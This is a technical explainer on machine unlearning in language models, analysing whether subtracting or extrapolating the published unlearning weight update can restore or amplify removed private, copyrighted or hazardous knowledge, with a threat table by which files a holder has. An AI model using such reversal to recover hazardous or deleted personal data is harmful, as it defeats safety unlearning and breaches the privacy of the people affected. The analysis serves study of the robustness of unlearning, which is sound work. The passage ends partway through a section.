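# Recovering Removed Knowledge from the Weight Difference Left by Machine Unlearning

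## What is an unlearning update, and who could use it?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it behaves as though it had never been trained on some part of its data. A large language model learns from text by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, and what it learns is spread across them. Deleting a document from the training files therefore does nothing to a model that has already learned from it. The developer has to run a procedure that changes the trained model's weights, producing a second model of the same shape. The unlearning update is the difference between the two models, weight by weight.

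An unlearning update is a file, so anyone who has it can subtract it from a model, scale it up or down, or add it to a different model. The developer computed it from the material that someone wanted removed, which raises the worry that it could help a stranger recover that material, or extract it more easily than before.

### Why developers remove knowledge

The older motive for unlearning is privacy. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act, people can ask a company to delete their data, and a model may have memorised some of it. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI*, give the example of a language model trained on bank data that will state a named customer's income in response to a well-worded prompt. Copyright holders have a similar complaint about books and news articles. The law treats deletion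 as either done or not done, but Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, point out that the available checks on a model give only probabilistic assurance.

More recently, developers have looked to unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge, such as virology that could help someone make a weapon. The usual safeguard is to train a model to refuse dangerous questions, but users keep finding prompts that get around the refusal ("jailbreaks"). Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue that an unlearned model is safer even after a successful jailbreak because it no longer has the knowledge. Barez and colleagues think unlearning is better suited to protecting privacy than to removing hazardous knowledge, because a private record is a specific, identifiable piece of data, whereas a model may rebuild a dangerous capability from harmless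 knowledge that it kept.

### Forget sets, retain sets and the standard of removal

The forget set is the data whose influence researchers want to remove, and the retain set is the data whose influence should stay. In a privacy case, the forget set is a known list of records. For hazardous knowledge, nobody has such a list, so the forget set is a sample meant to represent a whole field. Li and colleagues used biology papers from the PubMed archive and security documents from GitHub as the forget set, and Wikipedia text as the retain set.

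Exact unlearning means retraining from scratch without the forget set, or using another procedure that gives an equivalent result. Doing this for every removal request is far too expensive for a large language model, so developers use approximate unlearning, which is either a short additional training run or a direct edit of the weights. It is meant to produce a model similar to the one retraining would give.

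On a small scale, researchers can build the retrained model and compare the unlearned model with it. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) took a version of Llama 2 that was older than a collection of BBC news articles. They fine-tuned (trained further) one copy on both the forget and the retain articles, and another on the retain articles only. On questions about the forget set, the first copy scored 63.9 out of 100 for word overlap with the right answers. The second scored 33.1, presumably from general knowledge and chance overlap in wording. So zero is the wrong target for an unlearned model, and one that scores zero has probably lost more than the articles.

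### The main methods

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the forget set less probable instead of more probable. Jang and colleagues applied it to language models in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) and found little or no loss of general ability in larger models. But in Lee and colleagues' news test, plain gradient ascent reduced the scores on both the forget set and the retain set to zero.

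Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a corrected version of gradient ascent. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) derives it from a standard method for training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, by dropping the preferred answers and treating the forget set as the rejected ones. This multiplies each gradient-ascent step by 2rᵝ/(1 + rᵝ), where r is the text's current probability divided by its probability under the original model and β is a constant. The factor starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero as the text becomes improbable, so NPO's updates weaken where gradient ascent would keep lowering the probability. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) accordingly describes NPO as a stabilised form of gradient ascent.

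NPO's stability has limits, since NPO alone also scored zero on both the forget and retain sets in the MUSE news test. Developers usually add a second training term to preserve performance on the retain set. With such a term, NPO scored 40.5 on the retain set, compared with the original model's 55.2, but it still scored 54.6 on the forget-set questions, not far below the original's 63.9.

Representation misdirection (RMU) acts on hidden activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing an answer. It trains the model to move activations on hazardous text towards a fixed random vector, while a second loss term keeps activations on harmless text close to their original values. Barez and colleagues cite a finding that much of the effect comes from the noise this adds to activations in hazardous contexts, and that the knowledge may remain largely in place.

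Redirection to "I don't know" answers is ordinary fine-tuning on new data. The developer pairs questions about the forget set with a fixed refusal sentence and trains the model to produce it. The old answer becomes less likely only because the refusal becomes more likely.

In task-vector subtraction, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget set until the copy has memorised it, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original. Kim, Han and Choe (2024) found in *NegMerge* that accuracy on the forget and retain sets could vary by up to 15 percentage points depending on the settings of that fine-tuning run. Lee and colleagues list task vectors among the especially effective methods in their introduction, but in their results table the method barely lowered the score for reciting forget-set text word for word, from 58.4 to 57.2 on news and from 99.8 to 99.7 on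 books.

### The benchmarks

To build the privacy test *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. The experimenter fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs and then tries to make it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are fictitious, the model could have learned about them only from the fine-tuning data, and it takes little compute to train a comparison model without the ones to be unlearned. A statistical test then compares the two models on the probability each assigns to wrong answers relative to a paraphrase of the right one. None of the four baseline methods that Maini and colleagues tried did well. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

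MUSE, a benchmark by Lee and colleagues, uses real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It checks whether the unlearned model still reproduces the forget set verbatim or answers questions about it, and whether an outsider can tell that the text was in the training data. For developers, it measures performance on the retain set and how that performance holds up as forget sets grow and removal requests arrive one after another.

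WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge that is closely related to dangerous knowledge or is a precursor to it, because publishing the dangerous knowledge itself would be a hazard. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right.

Versions of the WMDP paper differ in the number of questions and the unlearning method. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions and a method named RMU, which moves activations towards random noise. The text of Li and colleagues and the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark* page have 4,157 questions and a method named CUT, which moves activations along the difference between "novice" and "expert" prompts. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) lists about 1,270 questions in biology, 1,990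 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry, which add up to the smaller total.

CUT lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity questions. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell from 58.5% to 57.0%. These scores measure how well the model answers exam questions, and Li and colleagues say that a model with a high WMDP score may still lack the reasoning to do harm with what it knows. The test bed is also dated, since both *Distinguishable Deletion* and *UnlearningSoup* (2026) still run WMDP on Zephyr-7B, a model from 2023, and MUSE on models of the same size.

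### The update as a vector

Write θ₀ for the weights of the original model, the one before unlearning, and θᵤ for the weights of the unlearned model. Each is a long list of numbers in the same order, so one can subtract them entry by entry:

Δ = θᵤ − θ₀

This Δ is the unlearning update. It also defines a straight line through the two models,

θ(α) = θ₀ + αΔ,

on which the position α = 0 is the original, α = 1 is the unlearned model and α = ½ is the model halfway between them. Negative values of α lie past the original, on the side away from unlearning. Going there is extrapolation.

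Ilharco and colleagues introduced the idea of calculating with such differences in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) and named it task arithmetic. They fine-tuned a pre-trained model on a task and subtracted the old weights θ from the new ones to get a task vector τ. The edited model is θ + λτ, where the user picks the number λ. Setting λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and a smaller positive λ applies less of the change. Adding the vectors of several tasks can give one model several skills, and a negative λ can remove a skill. Kim and colleagues describe how subtracting a vector trained on pictures of cars made an image model worse at recognising cars but left its general accuracy about the same.

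These operations are exact arithmetic on the weights, but their effects on behaviour are only approximate. A network's output is a highly nonlinear function of its weights, so adding task vectors together can produce behaviour that a linear approximation doesn't predict. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that adding vectors works to the extent that different tasks occupy roughly perpendicular directions in weight space, and that subtracting a vector too strongly harms general ability.

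An unlearning update is a task vector too, for the odd task of not showing the forget set. Subtracting it from the unlearned model gives

θᵤ − Δ = θᵤ − (θᵤ − θ₀) = θ₀.

Suppose unlearning moved one weight from 0.50 to 0.47. The entry in Δ is −0.03, and subtracting it from 0.47 gives 0.50 again. This works for every weight and every unlearning method, including exact retraining, as long as the two models have the same shape. Even a method that passed every test in TOFU, MUSE and WMDP could be reversed this way.

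The identity recovers only the original model, with the same weights and the same likelihood of outputting a private record. Getting a different model requires subtracting a different amount. Subtracting the update twice gives θ₀ − Δ, the point α = −1, where the weight in the example is 0.53. Finding out how a model behaves there takes experiments, because its behavior can't be derived algebraically.

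If the unlearning update is stored as an adapter, nobody has to subtract one model's weights from another's to get it. An adapter is a small set of added weights that a developer stores separately from the model it modifies. The most common type, LoRA, leaves each weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, BA. Together, these products for all the matrices the adapter modifies are the whole update. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, an adapter of rank 8 needs only 65,536 numbers, so the files are small and easy to share. Unlearning research routinely uses adapters. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) unlearned TOFU authors with adapters of rank 4 to 32, and *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* (2025) compared methods that all trained only adapters. If a developer ships the original model and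 an unlearning adapter as separate files, a user can run the original model by not loading the adapter.

A developer can also merge the adapter into the original weights and publish the sum, W + BA, as an ordinary model. Nobody can tell from the merged file alone how much of each number came from W and how much from the adapter. But if the adapter is also online, perhaps for people who already have the original model, anyone can compute BA and subtract it from the merged weights to recover W, though rounding in the stored numbers may leave tiny errors.

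### Restoration, amplification and who holds what

Restoration returns the removed knowledge to the level that the original model had, while amplification makes it easier to extract than it was from the original. Suppose the original model gives out someone's home address once in ten thousand attempts, and the unlearned model never does. If someone changes the unlearned model so that it again gives out the address once in ten thousand attempts, they have restored the knowledge. If the changed model gives it out once in ten attempts, they have amplified it.

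Experiments can distinguish restoration from amplification only on a measure where a model could score higher than the original. The original news model in MUSE scored 58.4 for reciting forget-set articles, so a higher score is possible and would suggest amplification. The original Harry Potter model scored 99.8, so a test on it could show restoration but could hardly show amplification.

What a person stands to gain depends on which files they have.

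| The holder has | How this can come about | Restoration | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model only | Downloaded an open model before any unlearning | Nothing to restore | No update to work with, only ordinary prompting and fine-tuning |
| Unlearned model only | The developer published only the unlearned version | Worth trying, but with no known direction to move in | Would first have to restore |
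| Unlearned model and update | Merged release, with its adapter also published | Complete, by one subtraction | Open to trial, since the holder can now compute the original |
| Both models | The original was public before the removal request | Nothing to restore | Open to trial, since the holder can compute the update |
| Update and a related model | Adapter published for one model, holder has a close relative | Possible at best, if the relative has itself gone through unlearning | Possible at best |

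Any two of θ₀, θᵤ and Δ determine the third, so someone with the unlearned model and the update can do everything that someone with both models can. Restoring the original model is itself a gain for someone who starts with only the unlearned model and the update. Someone with both models already had the knowledge, so the update is useful to them only if it makes extraction easier or shows where to look.

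It is easy to end up in that second position. Suppose a company releases a model openly, a customer later finds her records in it, and the company publishes a corrected version. Anyone who kept the old version and downloads the new one has both models. The old model contained an unknown number of private records, with no indication of which ones someone would want removed. Comparing the two models also gives them a weight difference that the company computed from this customer's records.

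Someone with only the unlearned model is at a disadvantage but can still learn about the removed data. Barez and colleagues review work in which a little fine-tuning restored unlearned knowledge, in some cases using harmless and unrelated text. Lee and colleagues found that, even without restoring the knowledge, a standard test could identify forget-set text as former training data because several unlearning methods had made it abnormally improbable. If a hospital's model has unlearned a patient's records, revealing that it once trained on them may already breach the patient's privacy.

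Someone who has the update Δ but only a related model, such as a different fine-tuned version of the same base, is not guaranteed to recover the removed knowledge. Subtracting Δ from a model other than θᵤ produces weights that nobody has trained or tested, and it takes experiments to find out whether the resulting model has that knowledge.

The table assumes that people have the models' weights. Someone who can only send prompts to a hosted model has none of these files, so they cannot do any of the subtractions. Li and colleagues propose this kind of hosted access for hazardous knowledge, with the provider serving the unlearned model to everyday users and the unrestricted one to approved users such as virology researchers. An approved user with access to both would see both models' answers but would not have the weights of either.

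## What does the update contain under each way of unlearning?

A toy model has a single weight, which stores the mean of its training data. Training it on 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30 gives a weight of 10. To delete the 30, the developer retrains on the other four numbers and gets 5. The update is therefore Δ = 5 − 10 = −5, and the line through the two models is θ(α) = 10 − 5α. At α = −4, the line reaches 10 + 20 = 30, the deleted number.

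Retraining worked perfectly here, since the unlearned model is exactly what a developer who had never seen the 30 would have. The 30 can't be calculated from the original model alone either, because infinitely many sets of five numbers have a mean of 10. But anyone who has both models and knows that five numbers went into the original can calculate the deleted one. For n numbers with mean m, deleting x gives Δ = (m − x)/(n − 1), so x lies at α = −(n − 1). Someone who doesn't know n learns only that the deleted number was above 10.

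Each position in between gives the mean the developer would get by counting the 30 a certain number of times. At α = −1 the weight is 15, which corresponds to counting it two and two-thirds times. In general, the count at position α is 4(1 − α)/(4 + α). This is zero for the unlearned model and one for the original, and it rises as α approaches −4. So extrapolation in this model has the same effect as retraining with extra copies of the deleted number, which is roughly what amplification would mean in a larger model. Past α = −4 the correspondence no longer holds. At α = −5 the weight is 35, and repeating the 30 can't produce a mean above every number in the data.

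If the developer deletes both 8 and 30, the mean drops to 4. The line then gives only the average of the two deleted numbers (19, at α = −1.5), because a single weight can't hold more than that. Other models keep far more of their data. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, stores the training examples themselves and gives each new input the label of the most similar one. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) shows that such a classifier can completely reveal a deleted example even to someone who can only query it before and after the deletion.

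### Exact unlearning of a trained model

A model with many weights has no formula as simple as the mean, but an approximation gives a similar result. Training lowers a loss, which for a language model is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the training text. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. Here g is the gradient of the loss on the forget set, summed over its examples and measured at the original model.

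If training has reached a minimum, the gradient of the total loss is zero there, so the gradient on the retain set must be exactly −g. Without the forget set, nothing cancels that −g any more, and the minimum lies somewhere else. Its distance depends on how sharply the retain-set loss curves. The Hessian H, a matrix of second derivatives, describes that curvature, and one step of Newton's method (a standard way to find a minimum from slope and curvature) gives

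Δ ≈ H⁻¹g.

Bertran, Tang and colleagues derive this in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024) for a single deleted example and a fully retrained model. It is an influence-function approximation, which estimates how one training example affects the final weights. In the example of the mean, if the loss is half the squared distance to each number, the gradient for the deleted number is 10 − 30 = −20 and the four remaining numbers each contribute 1 to the Hessian, so Δ = −20/4 = −5. The approximation is exact here because the loss is quadratic.

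Reversing the sign gives −Δ ≈ −H⁻¹g. A step along −g would be ordinary training on the forget set. Multiplying by H⁻¹ lengthens the step in directions that barely affect the retain-set loss and shortens it in directions that raise that loss sharply. To first order (treating the gradient as constant along the step), moving from the original weights to a slightly negative α changes the forget-set loss by −|α|gᵀH⁻¹g. This is a decrease if the retain-set loss curves upwards in all directions. So some amplification should occur even after flawless unlearning, at least close to the original weights.

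How well an outsider can recover the example itself from g is a separate problem and depends heavily on the kind of model. Bertran and colleagues worked with linear models and with linear layers on top of fixed features. A standard test for whether a record was in the training data did little better than guessing on a single linear model of this kind, and the danger came from having two models.

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum, that the forget set is small, and that H is invertible with positive eigenvalues. A large neural network may satisfy none of these assumptions, so for language models Δ ≈ H⁻¹g gives at best a rough direction for the update.

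### Noise from separate training runs

Retraining a neural network also adds something to Δ that has nothing to do with the forget set. Training starts from random weights and processes the data in random order, and two runs on identical data end at different weights. If the developer retrains with new random choices, then

Δ = (effect of the removal) + (difference between two runs).

Linear regression with a penalty on large weights has only one best solution, so every run that finishes training reaches it, and the second term is zero. This is one reason the simple models in Bertran and colleagues' experiments are clean cases.

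*UNMERGE* (Tang, Tan and Khanna, 2026) measured how large the second term can be by removing the five tree classes from a 100-class image classifier. Two models retrained independently without the trees differed from each other by a relative error of 0.72 to 0.73, while the original model differed from a retrained one by 0.75. If the two terms are roughly perpendicular, their squared lengths add, and the removal accounts for only about 5 to 8% of the squared length of Δ. This rough estimate is for removing a twentieth of the classes. Removing one person's records would presumably contribute much less.

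Subtracting all of Δ removes both terms and leaves the original model, so the noise does not harm restoration. Increasing |α| beyond that point magnifies both terms equally. The retrained model works well because a second training run found it, but no training run found the point on the opposite side of the original, so there is no particular reason to expect a working model there.

Approximate unlearning largely avoids this problem. It starts from the original weights, so Δ contains only the changes the unlearning procedure made, not the differences between two full training runs. The random order of the data still has some effect on those changes.

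### Gradient ascent

One step of gradient ascent adds the forget-set gradient to the weights, scaled by a learning rate η:

θᵤ = θ₀ + ηg, so Δ = ηg and −Δ = −ηg.

The right-hand side is a step of gradient descent on the forget set, which is ordinary training on the data the developer wanted to remove. In *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025) prove the corresponding result for fine-tuning. After one pass of plain full-batch gradient descent, a task vector is exactly −η times the gradient. For longer runs, it deviates by a term of order η² that depends on the curvature of the loss. The result isn't exact for optimisers like Adam, which developers commonly use, though Zhou and colleagues think the intuition carries over.

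For k steps of ascent the same kind of expansion gives

Δ ≈ kηg + ½k(k − 1)η²Hg,

where H is now the curvature of the forget-set loss. In k steps of real training on the forget set, the second term would have the opposite sign relative to the first, because gradients shrink as a model learns. In ascent they grow as the model gets worse. So −Δ is a longer and cruder step than the training run it resembles, and the later gradients in it come from a model that has already lost part of what it knew.

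How crude a gradient ascent update is depends on how far the ascent went. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gradient ascent on image tasks cut the largest model's accuracy on ImageNet, which was meant to be unaffected, from 75.5% to 16.3%, and left two smaller models below 1%. Most of such an update probably reflects general damage to the model. Zhou and colleagues found that when vision models were fine-tuned with gradient descent, which is stable, the gradients from the first five passes all pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities above 0.8 to the first. This may not hold when ascent is severely damaging the model.

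Moving slightly past the original model's weights changes the forget-set loss by about −|α|η‖g‖², so the gain depends on the squared length of the gradient. That length is close to zero for data the original model has memorised. Bertran and colleagues give a formula for the last layer of a classifier, which also applies to a language model choosing its next word. The gradient for the correct answer's bias is the model's probability for that answer minus 1. At a probability of 0.5 the gradient is −0.5, while at 0.999 it is only −0.001. If the model already recites a text with near certainty, the text's probability can also hardly rise any further.

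This also affects the direction of Δ. Ascent on a memorised text starts with tiny steps that grow as the text's probability falls, so most of the length of Δ comes from gradients computed some way from the original. Suppose the loss is ½w² for a single weight w, the original sits at w = 0.1, and ascent moves it to w = 1. Then Δ = 0.9, and the best point on the line, w = 0, is at α = −1/9. At α = −1 the weight is −0.8 and the loss is 0.32, sixty-four times the original's 0.005. If the original had learned the data less well and sat at 0.5, α = −1 would reach the minimum exactly. A language model's loss isn't a parabola, but the example suggests that amplification can help most where the original had only partly learned something, and that large negative values of α may overshoot.

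With the usual retain-set term added, Δ ≈ η(g − λgᵣ), where gᵣ is the retain-set gradient and λ sets the term's importance. −Δ then combines a descent step on the forget set with an ascent step on the retain set. These steps point in the same direction at an exact minimum of the total loss, where gᵣ = −g. Away from such a minimum, and especially later in the run, the retain term mostly repairs damage caused by ascent on the forget set. That damage is absent once the weights move past the original along −Δ, so reversing the repair there is likely to reduce general ability.

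### Negative preference optimization

NPO multiplies each text's gradient by its own weight, 2rᵝ/(1 + rᵝ). Every weight starts at 1, so NPO's first step is identical to a step of gradient ascent, and everything derived from that step also applies to NPO's first step.

The difference appears later. With β = 0.1 and a text of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), making each token about a fifth less likely makes the whole text 10¹⁰ times less likely (r = 10⁻¹⁰) and lowers its weight to 0.18. At r = 10⁻²⁰ the weight is 0.02. A text that the model has already stopped producing therefore adds almost nothing more to Δ, while one that is still about as likely as before unlearning keeps contributing at nearly full weight.

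The weights on the texts are all positive, so −Δ remains a descent direction for a weighted forget-set loss that emphasises the texts that are harder to unlearn. Because these weights shrink, NPO's update should also be shorter and stay closer to the region where the first-order argument holds. Reversing an NPO update should therefore be somewhat cleaner than reversing an ascent update. But NPO creates no gradient where the original had none, so a memorised forget set limits the gain here too.

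### Task-vector subtraction

Write τ for the weight change from fine-tuning a copy of the original on the forget set, and λ for the multiple of it that the developer subtracts:

θᵤ = θ₀ − λτ, so −Δ = λτ.

With its sign reversed, the published update is exactly a scaled version of the weight change from fine-tuning on the forget set. The fine-tuned copy therefore lies on the line at α = −1/λ, which is α = −1 when λ = 1 and α = −2 when λ = 0.5. If that copy reproduces the forget set better than the original model did, moving to this α amplifies the removed knowledge beyond its original level. The holder of the update doesn't need the forget set, because the developer has already done the training.

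*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* reports image experiments that include all three models on such a line. For the largest model size, average accuracy on the target tasks was 64.8% for the original, 94.0% for the fine-tuned copies and 19.0% after subtraction. The developer had to create the 94% models to make the 19% ones. The target tasks were skills such as recognising types of car, and private records could behave differently.

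This applies even if the original was never trained on the forget set, as can happen when the set consists of documents that stand in for a field of hazardous knowledge. Fine-tuning on them could give the copy knowledge that the original lacked, and the update would then contain that knowledge.

In *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) use λ = 1 to remove books. Their fine-tuning stage adds random labels, by pairing the opening of one passage with the continuation of another, and changes only the weights with the largest gradients. So −Δ is a fine-tune on the book with some noise, which is also made of text from the book. They remove books one at a time as requests arrive, starting each time from the latest unlearned model. If a developer published a new model after every request, the difference between consecutive versions would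 contain a fine-tune on one book.

Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, change the vector more. They fine-tune the pre-trained model, which has not yet learned any of the data in question, and multiply each entry of the resulting weight change by a number between 0 and 1 before subtracting it from the full model. In one variant, that number is the size of the forget-set gradient divided by the combined size of the forget-set and retain-set gradients. A weight whose retain-set gradient is three times as large as its forget-set gradient gets a factor of 0.25. A second variant squares the gradients, which makes the factor 0.1. The factors are meant to protect what the model should keep, but they also remove from −Δ much of what the forget set has in common with other data. Reversing the update would add further learning, concentrated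 on the weights that matter most for the forget set. The fine-tuned copy no longer lies on the line, so the effect of this further learning has to be tested by experiment.

The model that fine-tuning starts from may matter as much as how the developer scales the resulting vector. Fine-tuning a model on text it has already memorised produces tiny gradients, for the same reason as in gradient ascent, so the vector may contain little about that text. Cai and colleagues note that the task vectors in the MUSE benchmark started from the full model, which had already learned the forget set. These vectors barely lowered the scores for reciting the forget set.

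### Model State Arithmetic

Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, build a method called Model State Arithmetic around this problem. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Rezaei and colleagues fine-tune a checkpoint that hasn't yet seen the forget set and call the resulting weight change the forget vector f. A second fine-tune of the same checkpoint, on a sample of the retain set, gives a retain vector r. The unlearned model is

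θᵤ = θ₀ − af + br, so −Δ = af − br,

with two scales a and b that the developer chooses. Without the retain vector, the method shares the main property of task-vector subtraction completely, since −Δ is a scaled fine-tune on the forget set. With it, going past the original also subtracts a fine-tune on retained data. That should harm what the model is meant to know, although it would also cancel whatever the two vectors have in common, such as the format of questions and answers.

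The early checkpoint probably makes the update more revealing. On TOFU's largest task, removing 20 authors from a 7-billion-parameter model, Rezaei and colleagues had another language model judge whether each answer still matched the truth. The judge found no match for 53% of answers after plain task-vector subtraction and for 84% after Model State Arithmetic with the last clean checkpoint. For a model never trained on those authors, the figure was 99%. In another test, they trained a model on false statements about well-known people and places, which lowered its accuracy on questions about them from 64.8% to 44.3%. Model State Arithmetic brought accuracy back to 63.95%, while a plain task vector raised it only to 44.5%.

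Those comparisons could reflect other differences between the methods, but Rezaei and colleagues also ran an experiment that varied only the checkpoint. They trained a smaller model on the TOFU authors and then on ordinary web text, and computed forget vectors from the checkpoints just before and just after the TOFU training. TOFU's statistical test gives a probability that should be high when an unlearned model resembles one that never saw the authors. That probability was 0.70 with the earlier checkpoint and about 10⁻⁹ with the later one.

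A vector that removes more of the forget set when subtracted seems likely to supply more of it when added. This is an inference, because Rezaei and colleagues tested only subtraction. An original model that has fully memorised the data also has little to gain, however good the vector. Even so, −Δ seems more likely to carry usable information about the forget set for this update than for the others considered here.

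### Unmerge

Unmerge, the method in Tang, Tan and Khanna's paper, also subtracts from the weights, but without fine-tuning on the forget set. Tang and colleagues start from the change that training made to each layer of the original model. They run the forget set and the retain set through the model and record the main directions of the layer's inputs for each set. Then they fit a matrix τ_F that reproduces the training change on the forget directions, has little effect on the retain directions and stays small overall. The unlearned model is θ₀ − sτ_F, where s is a scale, so −Δ = sτ_F.

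The exact solution of this fitting problem keeps a fraction 1/(1 + γ + λσ²) of the training change along each forget direction. Here σ is the direction's overlap with the retain directions, from 0 to 1, λ sets the penalty for affecting the retain set, and γ sets the penalty for the solution's size. With λ = 9 and γ = 0, the solution keeps all of the change along a direction that only the forget set uses, and a tenth of the change along a direction fully shared with the retain set.

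So −Δ resembles a task vector in that it points towards what the model learned about the forget set. But it duplicates what the original already learned. With s = 1, moving to α = −1 would roughly double a layer's learned response to tree pictures along the directions used only for trees. That might make the model more confident or push later layers outside the range they can handle. Adding −Δ can't supply a fact that the original never learned, whereas fine-tuning on the forget set can.

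Tang and colleagues also show that the update captures what the forget examples have in common, not the individual examples. When they used the method to remove half the pictures in each tree class, accuracy fell by similar amounts on the removed and retained halves. The method did almost nothing when the pictures to remove were chosen at random. An Unmerge update for one customer's records might therefore reveal much less about them than the pair of means revealed about the number 30.

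### Representation misdirection and redirection

RMU is meant to replace h, the activation that a hazardous text produces at the target layer of the original model, with cu, a random vector with direction u and large length c. The informal research note *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* compares one model before and after RMU and finds that activations at the target layer grow sharply. The note describes the unlearned model as adding a large vector of "junk" in hazardous contexts and otherwise behaving normally.

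Suppose that RMU reaches its target exactly and that the activation changes in proportion to α. At position α it is then

h + α(cu − h),

which is h for the original, cu for the unlearned model and 2h − cu at α = −1. The original activation has doubled, but the model has also acquired the junk vector with its sign reversed. If cu is twenty times as long as h, even α = −0.05 adds junk as long as h itself while strengthening h by only 5%. So a model past the original should become incoherent on hazardous text for much the same reason as the unlearned model does.

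The forget loss in RMU measures only a distance between activations. It doesn't depend on which word comes next in the text, so there is no direct reason for Δ to contain answers to questions about that text. However, Δ contains information about which inputs trigger the junk activations, and therefore about the topic of the forget set.

RMU may be an exception. As implemented, it changes only the outgoing weights of certain neurons, and the research note suggests that neurons which used to contribute hazardous knowledge now output junk instead. In that case, −Δ would contain some of their old contributions along with the reversed junk. The note's preliminary tests of this idea were inconclusive, and even if it is right, those contributions would only duplicate what the original model already has.

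In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replace the random vector with a direction that stands for a concept, and their results show how much the content of Δ depends on that choice. Pushing activations on hazardous text towards a "truthfulness" direction lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP accuracy from 54.4% to 28.2% and raised its score on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness from 39.0% to 44.9%. A random direction lowered WMDP accuracy about as much, to 25.6%, but left truthfulness almost unchanged. By the same algebra as before, going past the original model with the truthfulness update should make the model less truthful, but the algebra gives no reason to expect it to become better at biology.

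For redirection to "I don't know", Δ = −ηq to first order, where q is the gradient of the loss on the refusal sentence, so adding −Δ = ηq makes the refusal less likely but doesn't favour the correct answer over the wrong ones. If the other answers share the probability the refusal loses in proportion to their own, removing the refusals entirely would raise the rate of correct answers from 50% to 51% in an original that refuses 2% of the time, and from 5% to 50% in one that refuses 90% of the time. A model without refusal training should therefore gain almost nothing, while a chat model that already declines dangerous questions could become easier to question, though the knowledge would already have been in the original.

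Tang and colleagues' measurements support the view that redirection adds something new to the weights. Two of the methods they compared train an image model to give wrong labels to the forget set, much like training a language model to refuse. Both lowered accuracy on the forget set but moved the weights further from those of a model retrained without it, raising the relative error from 0.75 for the original model to 0.82 and 0.91.

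### Predictions

The table applies these arguments to the two positions that matter most, so its entries are derived rather than measured. The entry for α = 0 is certain and the same for every method, because that position is the original model. The entries for negative α rest on first-order approximations, and only experiments that move the weights can test them.

| Method | What −Δ is, to first order | Derived for α = 0 | Derived for α below 0 |
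|---|---|---|---|
| Exact retraining, model with a single best solution | Descent on the forget set, adjusted for curvature | Restoration | Amplification, up to a point |
| Exact retraining, neural network with new random choices | The same, plus the difference between two runs | Restoration | Mostly magnified noise; weak amplification at best |
| Gradient ascent | Descent on the forget set | Restoration | Some amplification of half-learned data, little of memorised data; overshoot at large negative values |
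| NPO | Descent on the forget set, with more weight on stubborn texts | Restoration | As for gradient ascent, with less general damage |
| Task-vector subtraction | A scaled fine-tune on the forget set (exact) | Restoration | Amplification wherever the fine-tuned copy knows more than the original |
| Model State Arithmetic | A fine-tune of an earlier checkpoint on the forget set, minus one on retained data | Restoration | Amplification if the original has room to improve, with some loss of retained knowledge |
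| Unmerge | A second copy of what the original learned about the forget set as a group | Restoration | Perhaps more confidence, but no new facts and little about single records |
| RMU | The junk vector reversed, on forget-set inputs | Restoration | No amplification expected; incoherence on forget-set topics |
| Redirection to "I don't know" | Training away from the refusal sentence | Restoration | Little change, unless the original already refused often |

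## Does moving the weights past the original strengthen the removed knowledge?

There seems to be no published experiment that reverses a language model's unlearning update, continues past the original weights, and compares accuracy on the forget set with the original model's. The case for amplification therefore rests on a short mathematical argument and on experiments with other kinds of updates. In the closest experiment, researchers trained a model to memorise the forget set, then moved the weights in the opposite direction, past the original, to make the model forget it.

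### The first-order argument

Let K(α) be a measure of the removed knowledge at position α, such as a test score on the forget set. Near the original, a Taylor expansion gives

K(α) ≈ K(0) − bα − ½cα²,

where b is the rate at which K falls as the weights start to move towards the unlearned model, and c is the rate at which the fall speeds up. For a small step the last term hardly matters. If a small step towards the unlearned model lowers the score, an equal step the other way should then raise it by about the same amount.

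The unlearned model's low score doesn't prove that b is positive, because if the original model is at a peak, moving in either direction lowers the score. If unlearning lowers the score by D points in total and the model halfway between the original and the unlearned one has lost d points, the formula gives b = 4d − D. Suppose D is 40. If d is 20, the score changes linearly, and moving equally far past the original should raise it by 40 points. If d is 10, b is zero and every step past the original lowers the score. If d is 15, the score rises by 5 points at α = −0.5 and is back to the original's level at α = −1.

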